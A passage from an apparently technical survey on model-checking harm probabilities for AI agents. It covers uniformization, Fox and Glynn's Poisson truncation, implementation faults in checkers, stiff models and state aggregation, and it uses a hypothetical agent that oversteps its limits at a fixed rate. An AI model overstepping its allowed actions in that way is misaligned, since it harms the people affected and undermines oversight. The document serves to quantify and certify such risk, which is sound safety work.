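|---|---|---|---|
| operating | 299/300 | 1/300 | 0 |
| exposed | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| harm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This differs from the embedded chain only in the operating row. The embedded chain leaves the operating state at every step, but the uniformized chain stays there with probability 299/300. A move from a state to itself is called a self-loop, and for a state with exit rate E it has probability 1 − E/q. The state with the highest exit rate therefore has no self-loop when q equals that rate.

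The self-loops preserve the timing information that the embedded chain lacks. The uniformized chain takes six steps an hour on average, whatever state the agent is in. Each step from operating has a 1 in 300 chance of leading to exposed, so the agent leaves operating at a rate of 6/300, or 0.02 per hour, as in the CTMC. It stays in operating for an average of 300 steps, or 50 hours. It leaves exposed at the first step, after ten minutes on average.

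The constant rate also justifies using Poisson weights. In the CTMC, the number of transitions by time t depends on which states the agent visits. An agent that has just become exposed will probably move again within minutes, but an operating agent will probably not move in the next 24 hours. Poisson weights on the embedded chain would therefore give the wrong answer. In the uniformized chain, the number of steps by time t is independent of the path, so an analyst can find the probability of harm for each number of steps and then average the results with the Poisson weights.

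Katoen and colleagues state the result for until. The probability of satisfying Φ U[0,t] Ψ in the CTMC is a weighted average of the probabilities of satisfying Φ U≤k Ψ in the uniformized chain:

x(s, t) = Σ e^(−qt) (qt)^k / k! · x_k(s), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The PCTL recurrence produces the values x_k, so a checker can run that recurrence on the uniformized chain and add up the weighted values as it goes. An earlier algorithm ran forwards from one starting state at a time. Working backwards from the goal states gives the values for all starting states in one run, which divides the worst-case work by the number of states.

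A step-bounded probability on the uniformized chain depends on the rate q as well as on the agent's behaviour, because most of the steps are self-loops in which nothing happens. With q = 6, the probability of harm within 24 steps, which take four hours on average, is 0.00076. With q = 12, the average step would be half as long and the 24-step probability would fall to 0.00037, but the weighted average for any given number of hours would stay the same. A report that gives a step-bounded probability should therefore state which discrete chain it comes from, since the probability of harm within 24 steps on the embedded chain is 0.114.

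### Ten minutes by hand

A ten-minute horizon is short enough to calculate by hand. With t = 1/6 hour and q = 6, the average number of steps is qt = 1. The calculation starts from the operating state and uses the step-bounded values x_k and the Poisson weights.

With no steps or one step, harm is impossible, because the agent must first become exposed. With two steps, it becomes exposed with probability 1/300 and then does harm with probability 0.01, so x₂ = 1/30,000, or 3.33 × 10⁻⁵. With three steps, the agent can become exposed on the first step or the second, which gives x₃ = 299/300 × x₂ + 1/300 × 0.01, or 6.66 × 10⁻⁵. The recurrence supplies the rest:

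| Steps k | Probability of exactly k steps | Probability of harm within k steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3679 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3679 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1839 | 3.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.13 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0613 | 6.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0.0153 | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.41 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 or more | 0.0006 | at least 1.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ |

The products sum to about 1.225 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 12 in a million. The closed form gives the same figure, since S(t) is 0.99998775 at t = 1/6. The last row combines infinitely many terms, so a program needs a rule for how many of them to compute.

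Using the average number of steps instead of the weights would be a serious mistake for ten minutes, because the average is one step and the probability of harm within one step is 0. All of the risk comes from the 26 per cent of cases in which two or more steps fall within the ten minutes. Over 24 hours the average is 144 steps, and the 144-step value on the uniformized chain is 0.00474, which agrees with the exact result to three significant figures. The average works there because the probability of harm rises almost in a straight line over the likely numbers of steps, so the cases with more steps than average offset those with fewer.

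## Where can the sum be cut off, and how accurate is the answer?

Uniformization gives the probability of harm as a sum of infinitely many terms, so a program has to choose where to start and stop, calculate the Poisson weights in between, and bound the error from the terms it leaves out. The weights depend only on qt, the average number of steps, which is 144 for the three-state agent over 24 hours.

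### Why the textbook formula fails

The weight for k steps is e^(−qt) (qt)^k / k!. In double-precision arithmetic, results above about 1.8 × 10^308 overflow, and positive results below about 2.2 × 10^−308 underflow, losing digits or becoming zero. At qt = 144, the factor 144^k overflows from k = 143 onwards, which includes the most likely values of k.

A program can avoid computing powers and factorials by starting from e^(−qt), the weight for zero steps, and multiplying each weight by qt/k to get the next, where k is the next weight's number of steps. This works when qt is 144, where the starting value is about 3 × 10^−63. Once qt exceeds about 708, the starting value underflows, and if it becomes zero, every later weight is zero too. For the agent, qt reaches 708 at a horizon of just under five days.

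Logarithms prevent the underflow but lose accuracy. Chagaboina, Carrasco and Suñé, in *On the Computation of Poisson Probabilities*, give the example of computing the probability of exactly 1,001,000 steps when the average is one million. The logarithm of this probability is about −8.3, but the usual formula obtains it by subtracting two numbers of about 13.8 million. Most of their leading digits cancel, which loses about seven of the 16 available digits.

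### Fox and Glynn's algorithm

The algorithm in *Computing Poisson Probabilities* (Fox and Glynn, 1988) avoids these problems by never computing e^(−qt). The user supplies qt and a tolerance ε, which must be at least 10^−10. The algorithm returns left and right truncation points, L and R, and a weight for every number of steps from L to R. The probability that the number of steps falls outside this range is at most ε, apart from a negligible allowance for underflow.

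The truncation points come from bounds on the two tails of the Poisson distribution. Let N be the random number of steps and m the most likely number, which is qt rounded down. For a suitable multiplier c (k in the original paper),

- P(N ≤ m − c√(qt) − 3/2) ≤ b · e^(−c²/2) / (c√(2π))
- P(N ≥ m + c√(2qt) + 3/2) ≤ a · d · e^(−c²/2) / (c√(2π))

The factors a, b and d are close to 1.5, 1 and 1 when qt is large. The algorithm increases c in steps of 1 until each bound is below ε/2, then sets L and R at the corresponding distances from m, rounded outwards. Because e^(−c²/2) shrinks quickly, c rarely needs to exceed 7.

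Next the algorithm assigns an arbitrary positive weight w(m) to the most likely number of steps and works outwards:

- downwards, w(k−1) = w(k) · k/(qt);
- upwards, w(k+1) = w(k) · qt/(k+1).

The weights then have the correct ratios to one another but the wrong total. Fox and Glynn set w(m) to the largest representable number divided by 10^10 · (R − L). This makes underflow unlikely near the edges of the window and keeps the total ten orders of magnitude below the overflow threshold. The program can check for underflow in advance, without testing every weight, by using lower bounds on the Poisson probabilities at L and R.

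The last task is to add up the weights and divide by their total, W. The order of addition matters because adding a very small number to a very large one can leave the large one unchanged. If a program adds from left to right when qt is very large, the running total can become so large that adding each later weight doesn't change it, even though those weights together make up a substantial share of the total. Fox and Glynn therefore compare the weights at the two ends of the window, add the smaller one to the total, and repeat, moving inwards. The checker calculates the sum of w(k) · x_k, where x_k is the probability of harm within k steps, and divides that sum by W.

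Fox and Glynn prove that if the window contains at least 1 − ε of the probability, the error in the final answer is at most 2ε times the largest absolute value of x_k, assuming exact arithmetic. Here x_k is a probability, so the error is at most 2ε. Katoen and Zapreev (2006), in *Safe On-The-Fly Steady-State Detection for Time-Bounded Reachability*, halve this bound to ε for quantities that never change sign, which include all probabilities.

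### The window for 24 hours

With qt = 144 and ε = 10^−6, each tail may contain at most 5 × 10^−7. For the left tail, c = 4 gives a bound of 3.4 × 10^−5, which is too large, and c = 5 gives 3.0 × 10^−7. Rounding 144 − 5 × 12 − 1.5 = 82.5 down gives L = 82.

The right-hand bound holds only for c up to √(qt)/(2√2), which is 4.2 when qt is 144, so the analyst cannot use c = 5. For any qt below 400, Fox and Glynn calculate R as if qt were 400. The bound is then valid up to c = 7, which is enough for the smallest permitted tolerance. This is safe because a large number of steps is less likely when the average number of steps is smaller. With c = 5, the bound is 4.5 × 10^−7, and R is 400 + 5√800 + 1.5, rounded up to 543.

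This is much further out than necessary. Adding up the exact Poisson probabilities shows that R could be 206, where the right tail contains 4.8 × 10^−7. Another option is a Chernoff bound, an exponential limit on the tail that holds for any qt. LINE Solver's *ctmc_foxglynn.m*, part of a performance-analysis package from Imperial College London, starts from Fox and Glynn's estimates and then uses a Chernoff bound to tighten and certify them. For qt = 144 the three approaches give:

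| Method | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Glynn's recipe | 82 | 543 |
| Chernoff bound | 85 | 213 |
| Exact tails | 89 | 206 |

The checker multiplies by the matrix P once for each step up to R, so R largely determines the amount of computation. The recipe takes about 2.6 times as many multiplications as using the exact tails would. It also leaves out far less probability than the user allowed, about 7.5 × 10^−9 on the left and practically nothing on the right.

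The waste is proportionally smaller for long horizons, because the recipe uses the actual value of qt once it reaches 400. Florian's thesis (2014), *Efficiently Computing Poisson Probabilities for Model Checking Continuous-time Markov Chains*, which implements the algorithm for the model checker Storm, gives a window from 385 to 660 for qt = 500 and the same tolerance, though the formula gives 386 for the left end. For the three-state agent over a year, qt is 52,560 and the window runs from 51,412 to 54,183. The number of weights grows only with the square root of qt, so the program needs about 2,800 weights for 54,183 steps. It still has to run the recurrence through the steps before L, because each x_k depends on the one before it.

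### Corrections and a faulty implementation

*Understanding Fox and Glynn's "Computing Poisson probabilities"* is a 2011 report on the algorithm by David N. Jansen. A post signed David, evidently by Jansen, on a mailing list for MRMC, a model checker from RWTH Aachen, said that the report pointed to some errors and that he had put corrections into a separate branch of MRMC. ORIS, another analysis package, follows Jansen for the truncation points and the 1988 paper for the weights, according to its documentation (ORIS Tool, *Class FoxGlynn*).

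Later programmers do not always describe the corrections accurately. In a comment in the LINE code, a programmer attributes the factor d in the right-hand bound to Jansen and claims that the original paper omits it, but Fox and Glynn's published bound includes it. The factor raises the bound by less than 1 per cent when qt is at least 25 and c is at least 3.

A programming error in MRMC had much larger effects. In *Other serious problem in the Fox Glynn implementation*, Amparore reported to the MRMC developers that, with a tolerance of 10^−7 and values of qt from 25 to 40, the program returned left truncation points L from 23 to 38 when L should have been 0. Amparore traced the problem to an upper limit on the search for c, which was meant to keep L from becoming negative. For these values of qt, the search reached the limit before it found a suitable c, and the program left c at zero. This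 put L only two steps below the average.

An L in that position cuts off almost every term below the average. The lost terms hold 32 per cent of the Poisson probability at qt = 25 and 35 per cent at qt = 40, although the user had asked for an error of at most one in ten million.

For the three-state agent, the faulty range corresponds to horizons between 4 hours 10 minutes and 6 hours 40 minutes. It includes the five-hour deployment period that would keep the agent's probability of harm below 0.1 per cent. At five hours, qt is 30, and the faulty L of 28 discards 33 per cent of the Poisson probability. The true probability of harm is 0.00096. Dividing the remaining weights by their reduced total would give 0.00106, because only the longer runs are left, and the checker would wrongly report a violation. Without rescaling, the result would be 0.00071. This error is more dangerous because it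 could make an unsafe system appear to satisfy its threshold.

Fox and Glynn suggest checking that the ratio w(m)/W is close to the Poisson probability of exactly m steps, computed separately. This check would have exposed the fault, because for qt = 30 that probability is 0.073 but the faulty window gives 0.109.

Florian found another fault in MRMC while comparing model checkers. In a model of an embedded control system, the highest exit rate was about 0.085, but MRMC computed it as around 90 and performed roughly 1,000 times as many multiplications as Storm or PRISM. Since q may exceed the highest exit rate, overestimating that rate slows the computation but doesn't by itself make the answer wrong.

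### Comparing the answer with the threshold

A checker should report an interval that is certain to contain the probability of harm. If it uses true Poisson probabilities as weights, the truncated sum is a lower bound, because the omitted terms cannot be negative. Adding the omitted Poisson probability gives an upper bound, because no x_k exceeds 1. For 24 hours and the exact-tail window from 89 to 206, the truncated sum is 0.0047398 and the omitted probability is 8.2 × 10^−7. The probability of harm therefore lies between 0.0047398 and 0.0047407.

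The interval is slightly different for Fox and Glynn's weights, because dividing by W makes each weight a little too large. If the normalised answer is A, the true probability lies between (1 − ε)A and A + ε(1 − A). For A = 0.00474 and ε = 10^−6, the answer can be too high by at most 5 × 10^−9 but too low by almost 10^−6, and underestimating the probability of harm is the more dangerous error.

The system satisfies the harm property if the upper limit is at most p and violates it if the lower limit is above p. If p lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and the analyst should repeat the calculation with a smaller tolerance.

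A tolerance of 10^−6 is ample for the three-state agent over 24 hours with a threshold of half a per cent, but it would be far too large for a threshold of one in a billion. If a checker returned 4 × 10^−10 for a much safer system with that tolerance, the true probability could still be 1,000 times the threshold. A tolerance of 10^−10 would give an upper limit of 5 × 10^−10 and confirm that the probability is below the threshold.

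The extra accuracy requires very little extra computation. At qt = 144, going from 10^−6 to 10^−10 raises c from 5 to 7 and R from 543 to 600. But 10^−10 is the smallest tolerance that Fox and Glynn permit, so their general guarantee cannot be used to confirm that a system meets a threshold of 10^−12, however safe the system is. Doing so requires another tail bound, such as the Chernoff bound in LINE, where the default tolerance is 10^−12.

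PRISM's defaults are looser. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* gives a default convergence threshold of 10^−6 for iterative calculations, which is relative unless the user chooses an absolute one. This threshold determines when the calculation stops, but doesn't bound the error of the final answer. PRISM also offers fast adaptive uniformization, which keeps only the relevant part of a large model in memory. By default, it ignores further steps once their probability falls below 10^−6 and discards any state with a probability below 10^−12. Discarding 1,000 states just under that limit could remove nearly 10^−9 of probability, almost the entire threshold in a one-in-a-billion claim.

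### Stopping before R

Many model checkers save time by stopping before R if the probabilities appear to have settled. This shortcut, called steady-state detection, can fail when harm accumulates slowly. Katoen and Zapreev showed that several model checkers stopped too early and gave wrong results, both on a very simple chain built for the purpose and on a common benchmark, a workstation cluster.

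If the three-state agent's damage rate were 100 times lower, at 0.0006 per hour, and the human's rate were raised to keep the exit rate at 6, the true probability of harm within 24 hours would be about 4.75 × 10^−5. From the operating state, the probability of harm within k steps would rise by only about 3.3 × 10^−7 with each step. A checker that stops when no value changes by more than 10^−6 would therefore stop after two steps and report 3.3 × 10^−7, which is more than 140 times too low. This error comes from the stopping test, so a smaller ε for the Poisson tails would not fix it.

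With a relative test, the computation would continue in this case, because a rise from zero to 3.3 × 10^−7 is large in relative terms. Katoen and Zapreev derive safe stopping criteria from the structure of the modified chain, in which goal states and failed states are absorbing. PRISM users can turn off steady-state detection with the option "-nossdetect", and doing so seems sensible for any harm property with a very low threshold.

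### Thresholds inside other formulas

A nested formula can turn a tiny numerical error into a large one. Consider a timed version of the early-warning property for the three-state agent:

P≤0.05 [ F[0,24] P≥0.010108 [ F[0,1] harm ] ]

A warning state is now one from which harm within the next hour has a probability of at least 0.010108. From the exposed state, that probability is 0.0101075. The difference is less than 10^−6, so a calculation with a tolerance of 10^−6 cannot determine whether the exposed state meets the inner threshold and counts as a warning state. If it does, the outer probability is 38 per cent, the chance of becoming exposed within the day. If it doesn't, only harm itself counts, and the outer probability is 0.47 per cent.

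The inner threshold is contrived, but a model with millions of states may well have some whose probabilities lie this close to a threshold. A checker can handle them by sorting states into three groups: those that certainly satisfy the inner formula, those that certainly don't, and those it cannot yet classify. It then calculates the outer probability twice, excluding the unclassified states from the goal to get a lower limit and including them to get an upper limit. In the example, the limits are about 0.47 per cent and 38 per cent. The outer threshold of 5 per cent lies between them, so the result is "undecided" and the analyst has to repeat the inner calculation with a smaller tolerance. With a tolerance of 10^−7, the exposed state's probability is clearly below the inner threshold, and the agent satisfies the property.

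This approach gives a bounding semantics, in which a formula can be true, false or undecided. Negation swaps the two limits, because the complement of an upper limit on the states that satisfy a formula is a lower limit on the states that don't.

### What decidability adds

The decision procedure of Aziz and colleagues is guaranteed to give a definite answer even when the probability is extremely close to the threshold, but it is of little direct use for checking a system. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification*, describe the algorithm as impractical. Before doing any number theory, it splits a chain of untils over k formulas into as many as (k − 1)^(k−1) cases, which is 3,125 for six formulas.

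The original procedure also gives wrong results on some Markov chains. It is correct when a chain is stratified, which means roughly that its transitions never go back against the order of the formulas in the until. The three-state agent is not stratified for "operating until exposed until harm", because the human can return it from exposed to operating. Zhang and colleagues fix this by combining the chain with a small automaton that tracks a path's progress. In the combined chain, a path that goes back enters an absorbing failed state. The construction preserves the probability of the formula, takes time and space linear in the size of the chain and the number of formulas, and extends decidability to all finite CTMCs.

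There is a more practical method for harm properties, which have only one until operator. *Precisely deciding CSL formulas through approximate model checking for CTMCs* (Feng and Zhang, 2017) proves that the efficient approximate algorithm can serve as the core of an exact one. The basic idea is to keep reducing the tolerance until the threshold lies outside the interval. For the three-state agent with a 24-hour horizon and any rational threshold, this must eventually happen because the probability cannot equal the threshold.

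The closer the two numbers are, the more digits are required, and a difference of 10^−20 would need more than double precision. The result also treats the rates in the model as exact. If those rates are estimates, a difference that small has no practical meaning.

### Rounding errors and uncertain rates

The truncation interval accounts only for the omitted terms. Rounding adds a separate error, which Fox and Glynn estimate by counting arithmetic operations. Each new weight takes two operations, so reaching the weight at R = 543 from the middle of the distribution takes about 800. In double precision the accumulated relative error is around 10^−13 at worst, far below a tolerance of 10^−6. All the weights are positive, so adding them causes no cancellation. To guard against rounding in L and R themselves, Fox and Glynn suggest dividing the intended tolerance by ten.

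A program can give a guarantee that covers rounding errors by using interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation. Chagaboina and colleagues used an interval arithmetic library to compute rigorous reference values for Poisson probabilities. Applying interval arithmetic to a whole model would be slower, but it would replace an estimate of the rounding error with a proven limit.

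Errors in the rates are likely to affect the answer much more than either of these. In the three-state agent, the probability of harm within 24 hours is almost proportional to the damage rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent higher than the modeller's figure of 0.06 per hour, the probability would rise by about 4.7 × 10^−5, nearly 50 times the tolerance of 10^−6.

A modeller is unlikely to know the rate that precisely. Suppose one of 100 recorded exposures ended in harm. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that an exposure ends in harm then runs from 0.025 to 5.4 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probability of harm within 24 hours could be from about 0.012 to 2.6 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 per cent lies well inside that range, so the modeller would need to observe more exposures, and a smaller ε would not help.

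## Is the calculation feasible when fast actions meet a long horizon?

When qt is large, running the recurrence costs far more than computing the Poisson weights, because R is then close to qt itself. Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, in *Time-Bounded Model Checking of Infinite-State Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, put the total work at the number of transitions in the model times a number of terms of order qt. For a horizon of one year and a tolerance of 10^−6, the two costs are roughly:

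| Exit rate of the fastest state | Average steps qt | Weights | Multiplications by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per hour | 52,560 | 2,800 | 54,000 |
| 1 per second | 31.5 million | 68,000 | 31.6 million |
| 1,000 per second | 31.5 billion | 2.1 million | 31.5 billion |

The first row describes the three-state agent, and a more detailed model of the same agent could belong in the last row. Suppose the modeller splits the operating state into "thinking" and "calling a tool". The agent alternates between the two and spends an average of a millisecond in each. It can overstep only while calling a tool, at a rate of 0.04 per hour. Since it spends half its operating time calling tools, the average rate is still 0.02 per hour, and the probability of harm within a year is still 0.826.

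Checking this four-state model takes about four minutes at a billion scalar multiplications a second. At the same speed, a model with a million states, ten transitions from each state and the same fastest rate would take about ten years, ten times the length of the horizon.

Numerical analysts call a model stiff when its fastest and slowest rates differ by many orders of magnitude. Uniformization is slow on stiff models because it uses one rate q for every state, so a single fast state makes all the others take tiny steps. In the split model an exposure still lasts ten minutes, but that is now 600,000 steps on average, nearly all of them self-loops. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) write in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* that uniformization scales to CTMCs with millions of states, but even a small model can be slow to solve if it is stiff.

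Rounding errors could also exceed the tolerance of 10^−6. In the worst case, a relative error of 10^−16 at each step would add up to about 3 × 10^−6 over a year.

### Stopping when the values settle

Katoen and Zapreev's experiments show how steady-state detection can stop too early. In their artificial chain, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.00005 after the first step and grows by only about 2.5 × 10^−9 with each further step. PRISM 2.1 compared each step's value with the previous one and, with an absolute threshold of 10^−6, stopped after two steps. ETMCC, another early model checker, compared values ten steps apart and stopped after 20. Both would give about 0.00005 for any longer horizon, although the true probability approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

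With PRISM's default relative threshold of 10^−6, the calculation still stopped prematurely, but at longer horizons. This happened at 1,050,000 time units or more on the artificial chain and at 28,000 or more on the workstation cluster, which has about 5,000 states.

Fast models reach that point sooner in simulated time. If the probability of harm rises by a constant amount at each step, its relative rise at step k is about 1/k, which falls below 10^−6 after a million steps. The split model takes a million steps in 17 minutes. Its risk rises faster than linearly at first, so the test would stop the calculation after about 24 minutes instead. The checker would then report a probability of 0.00005 for the whole year.

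Katoen and Zapreev's safe test measures how much probability is still undecided. It first merges any group of states that the system can never leave into one absorbing state. The probability of reaching the goal can then rise by at most the probability that remains in non-absorbing states, and the calculation may stop once this is below a quarter of the tolerance. The test requires their backward algorithm to track a second set of values, which doubled the run time until the test succeeded. After that, a longer horizon added no run time.

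This test keeps a rigorous error bound, but it would not help with the running example. There, the undecided probability is the chance that the agent has done no harm so far, and it takes about 8.7 years to fall below 2.5 × 10^−7. Safe detection saves time when runs end quickly, in harm or in safety, but this agent works indefinitely and rarely does harm.

### Squaring and Krylov methods

Repeated squaring can cover a year in a few dozen operations. The analyst divides the year by 2^35, or about 34 billion, to get an interval with less than one step on average. Seventeen multiplications give an accurate transition table for that interval, and 35 squarings extend it to the full year.

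The truncation error at most doubles with each squaring, so the analyst can choose the first tolerance to be 2^35 times smaller than the final one. All the entries are non-negative, and leaving out terms can only lower them, so in exact arithmetic the result is a lower bound with a known gap to the upper bound. Rounding errors can also double with each squaring, and in double precision they could again reach a few millionths. Certifying the result would require interval arithmetic or more digits.

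As with step horizons, the obstacle is the size of the filled-in table. For 1,000 states, a full table has a million entries, and 35 squarings take about 35 billion scalar multiplications, or about half a minute at a billion multiplications per second. Stepping through the year instead would take more than three and a half days at the same speed if each state had ten transitions. With a million states, the table alone would take up eight terabytes.

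Krylov methods work without this table. They start from a vector v, such as the one with a 1 for each harm state, and repeatedly multiply by the rate matrix Q to get Qv, Q²v and so on, typically up to a few dozen vectors. They then approximate the answer with a combination of these vectors, which only requires the exponential of a matrix with a few dozen rows. Longer horizons are divided into shorter stretches, handled one after another. The split model has only four states, so four vectors give an exact answer, apart from rounding.

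On large models, the usual Krylov programs estimate the error from the last few vectors and use that estimate to choose the length of the next stretch. The estimate is often good but not guaranteed, and the computed probabilities can be slightly negative. Proven bounds exist, but the standard ones depend on the size of Q and become useful only when the number of vectors exceeds the number of uniformization steps in the stretch. Guaranteeing the error with such a bound therefore again takes work of order qt. Krylov methods are sensible for exploring a stiff model, but their usual output is not enough to certify a harm property.

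### Changing the rate along the way

Adaptive uniformization replaces the single rate q with one that depends on the states the system could be in after the steps taken so far. The three-state agent is an ideal case. It starts in the operating state, so the first step can use the rate 0.02. After that step it must be in the exposed state, which requires the rate 6. After the next step it is in either the operating state or the harm state, so 0.02 is enough again. A year then takes about 350 steps on average instead of 52,560.

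Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of steps no longer follows a Poisson distribution, which makes the weights harder to compute. The truncation error still has a rigorous bound if the program computes the new weights accurately.

The method does not help on the split model, because the agent could be thinking or calling after almost any number of steps, so the rate stays at 1,000 per second. It helps most when the fast states are many steps from the start, as in a chemical model where reactions speed up only as molecules accumulate.

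Zhang and colleagues use a related idea to limit the number of states. Their program takes the highest exit rate among the starting states, calculates how many steps that rate requires, and explores the model to that depth. If it finds a state with a higher exit rate, it recalculates the depth and explores further. States beyond the final depth cannot change the answer by more than the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues report significant speed-ups on finite models with more than 10^8 states, but warn that the depth may become excessive for very long horizons. If exit rates grow without limit, the search may never end.

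### Merging the fast states

The remaining option is to remove the fast moves from the model. If thinking and calling both led to an overstep at 0.02 per hour, they would be bisimilar, and merging them would give back the three-state agent with no error. Zapreev (2008), in *Model Checking Markov Chains*, found that doing this exact merging and then checking the smaller chain often took less time than checking the original.

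In the split model the two overstep rates are 0 and 0.04, so merging is only approximate. An older criterion, quasi-lumpability, lets states share a block if their rates into every other block differ by at most a fixed amount. Spork and colleagues object that this guarantees little about behaviour over a limited time. The objection is serious for rare harm because, with a tolerance of 0.06 per hour, an exposed state that does damage at that rate would count as equivalent to one that never does any.

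Spork and colleagues instead set separate tolerances, ε for the difference in transition probabilities and δ for the relative difference in exit rates. In a DTMC, the probabilities of reaching a goal within k steps from two states within tolerance ε are known to differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, and Spork and colleagues use uniformization to extend this result to CTMCs. If the exit rates are equal, averaging over the Poisson weights gives a bound of 1 − e^(−εqt).

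For the split model, this error bound is valid but too loose to be useful. Replacing the overstep rates of 0 and 0.04 with 0.02 changes each transition probability by only 5.6 × 10^−9, but 24 hours contain 86 million steps. The bound is therefore 38 per cent over 24 hours and nearly 100 per cent over a year. The actual error is below 10^−8 in both cases, because the agent switches so quickly that the two deviations from 0.02 cancel. Spork and colleagues prove that their bounds are tight when δ is zero, so a better bound has to use more information about the chain.

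*Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (Hu, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) uses this kind of cancellation. It averages the mean waiting times of the states in a block and, separately, the probabilities of where each state leads next. This amounts to averaging the rates, with each state weighted by the mean time spent there per visit. Merging thinking and calling this way gives an overstep rate of exactly 0.02 per hour. The moves between them disappear inside the block, so q falls from 3.6 million per hour to 6, and a year again takes 54,000 multiplications.

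The average assumes that the system visits each state in a block equally often, which is true of thinking and calling but not in general. In Hu and colleagues' example, the first state has exit rate 2 and moves to the second with probability 1/2. The second has exit rate 8 and moves to an absorbing state h with probability 1/4. If h is harm, the probability of eventually reaching it is 1/8 from the first state, 1/4 from the second, and 1/6 from the merged block. Merging therefore overstates the risk from the first state and understates it from the second.

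Hu and colleagues prove a bound on this error for every horizon and starting state, and checked the results in the proof assistant Lean 4. Evaluating the bound requires two quantities per block, the solution of the merged chain and coefficients computed in advance from the original rates, so the analyst never has to solve the original chain. The bound is the most promising of the recent results for a stiff harm model, though the paper only sketches the algorithm for evaluating it.

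Other recent bounds cover the whole distribution over states. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) derives them for continuous time without uniformization and gives two algorithms that look for a merging with a low bound. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (2025) also accounts for the distance between states, but some of its bounds grow exponentially with the horizon when the chain has negative curvature, which means roughly that runs from neighbouring states tend to drift apart. Such a bound is still rigorous, but over a year it could easily exceed 1.

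Checking a harm property requires only an upper limit on the probability of harm, which interval methods can supply. Hu and colleagues list these methods among the conservative alternatives. The analyst merges the fast states but keeps the lowest and highest rates out of the block instead of an average. In the split model, the overstep rate then lies between 0 and 0.04 per hour. Earlier exposure never lowers the risk, so the worst case is a constant rate of 0.04, which gives a probability of harm of at most 0.0094 within 24 hours. This limit is twice the true value, but it is proven and takes only a few hundred multiplications to compute. It is low enough to certify a threshold of 1 per cent, but not 0.5 per cent.

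## What counts as one step when the system is an AI?

A model checker counts transitions, and the modeller decides which events become transitions. For an AI system, a transition could be a generated token, a conversation turn, a tool call, a change of abstract state, an opportunity to break a safety rule or a tick of a clock.

The choice of unit greatly changes what a harm property means. Suppose an agent works for four hours, generating 200,000 tokens, making 300 tool calls and exchanging ten messages with its user. At these rates, a horizon of 1,000 tokens covers a little over a minute, 1,000 seconds is about 17 minutes, 1,000 tool calls cover more than three such sessions, and 1,000 messages cover a hundred sessions.

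### Tokens

The token is the easiest step to define. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* defines a state as the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. Each new token is one transition, with the probability the language model assigns to that token. If the text is limited to L tokens, the result is a finite DTMC. The memoryless assumption holds because each state contains the whole history of the text.

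The harmful reachability of a prompt, H_L, is the total probability of all texts of length L that an evaluator judges harmful. This resembles the probability of F≤L harm, but the evaluator judges the text as a whole. If a text gives dangerous instructions in its first 50 tokens and then retracts them, an evaluator might judge the first 50 tokens harmful but the full text harmless. H_L could therefore fall as L grows, while the probability of bounded until cannot. Bounded until is the better definition for a user who reads the text as it appears and can act on the instructions at once.

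*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* reports calculations in which one step is one token. At each state, the program keeps the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit α or their number reaches a limit k. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. Most of the formulas use "eventually" without a step bound, so the horizon is the depth of the tree, which ranges from two to ten tokens.

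In one experiment, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 0.0365, and the probability for female terms was 0.0030. Each calculation needed more than 250,000 states, and the one for male terms took about 13 hours, including the time to build the model. In another experiment, two models continued the opening words of *Lolita*. After five tokens, the probability that the text closely matched the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

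These figures are exact for the reduced tree but only lower bounds for the language model. With α = 0.8, the program may discard a fifth of the probability at each token, so after five tokens the tree may retain only 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, and less if the limit k takes effect first. To certify a harm property, an analyst would have to count all the discarded probability as harmful. The program could discard only about one part in a million at each token to keep the discarded total below 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens, which would make the tree vastly larger.

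A token horizon limits the length of the text, which is sensible when the text itself is the harm but poorly suited to an agent that acts. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its first tool call, a 1,000-token horizon ends before that call, however dangerous the call is. Language models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same horizon may cover more text for one model than for another.

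### Conversation turns

A horizon of ten turns limits how many times the user and the agent exchange messages. This is useful when the user reviews every reply, because the horizon then also counts the opportunities for a human to intervene. But it doesn't limit how much the agent does in each turn, which could be writing a single sentence or working unsupervised all night.

### Decisions and tool calls

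*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) counts each decision by the language model as one step. The program starts from an MDP that describes a task, turns each state into a prompt, and asks the language model which action to take. It then adds the states that can follow this action and repeats the process until it finds no new ones. Because the language model has chosen an action in each of these states, the result is a DTMC, which the model checker Storm can analyse.

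The tasks are small. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice and must not fall into a hole. It moves in the intended direction with probability about one third and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel.

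Mistral, the fifth model on the ice, never fell in, but its chain has only four reachable states. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral cannot have reached it. The four states and ten transitions match an agent that always tries to walk off the top edge and slides along the top row forever. A harm property alone cannot distinguish this policy from a competent one.

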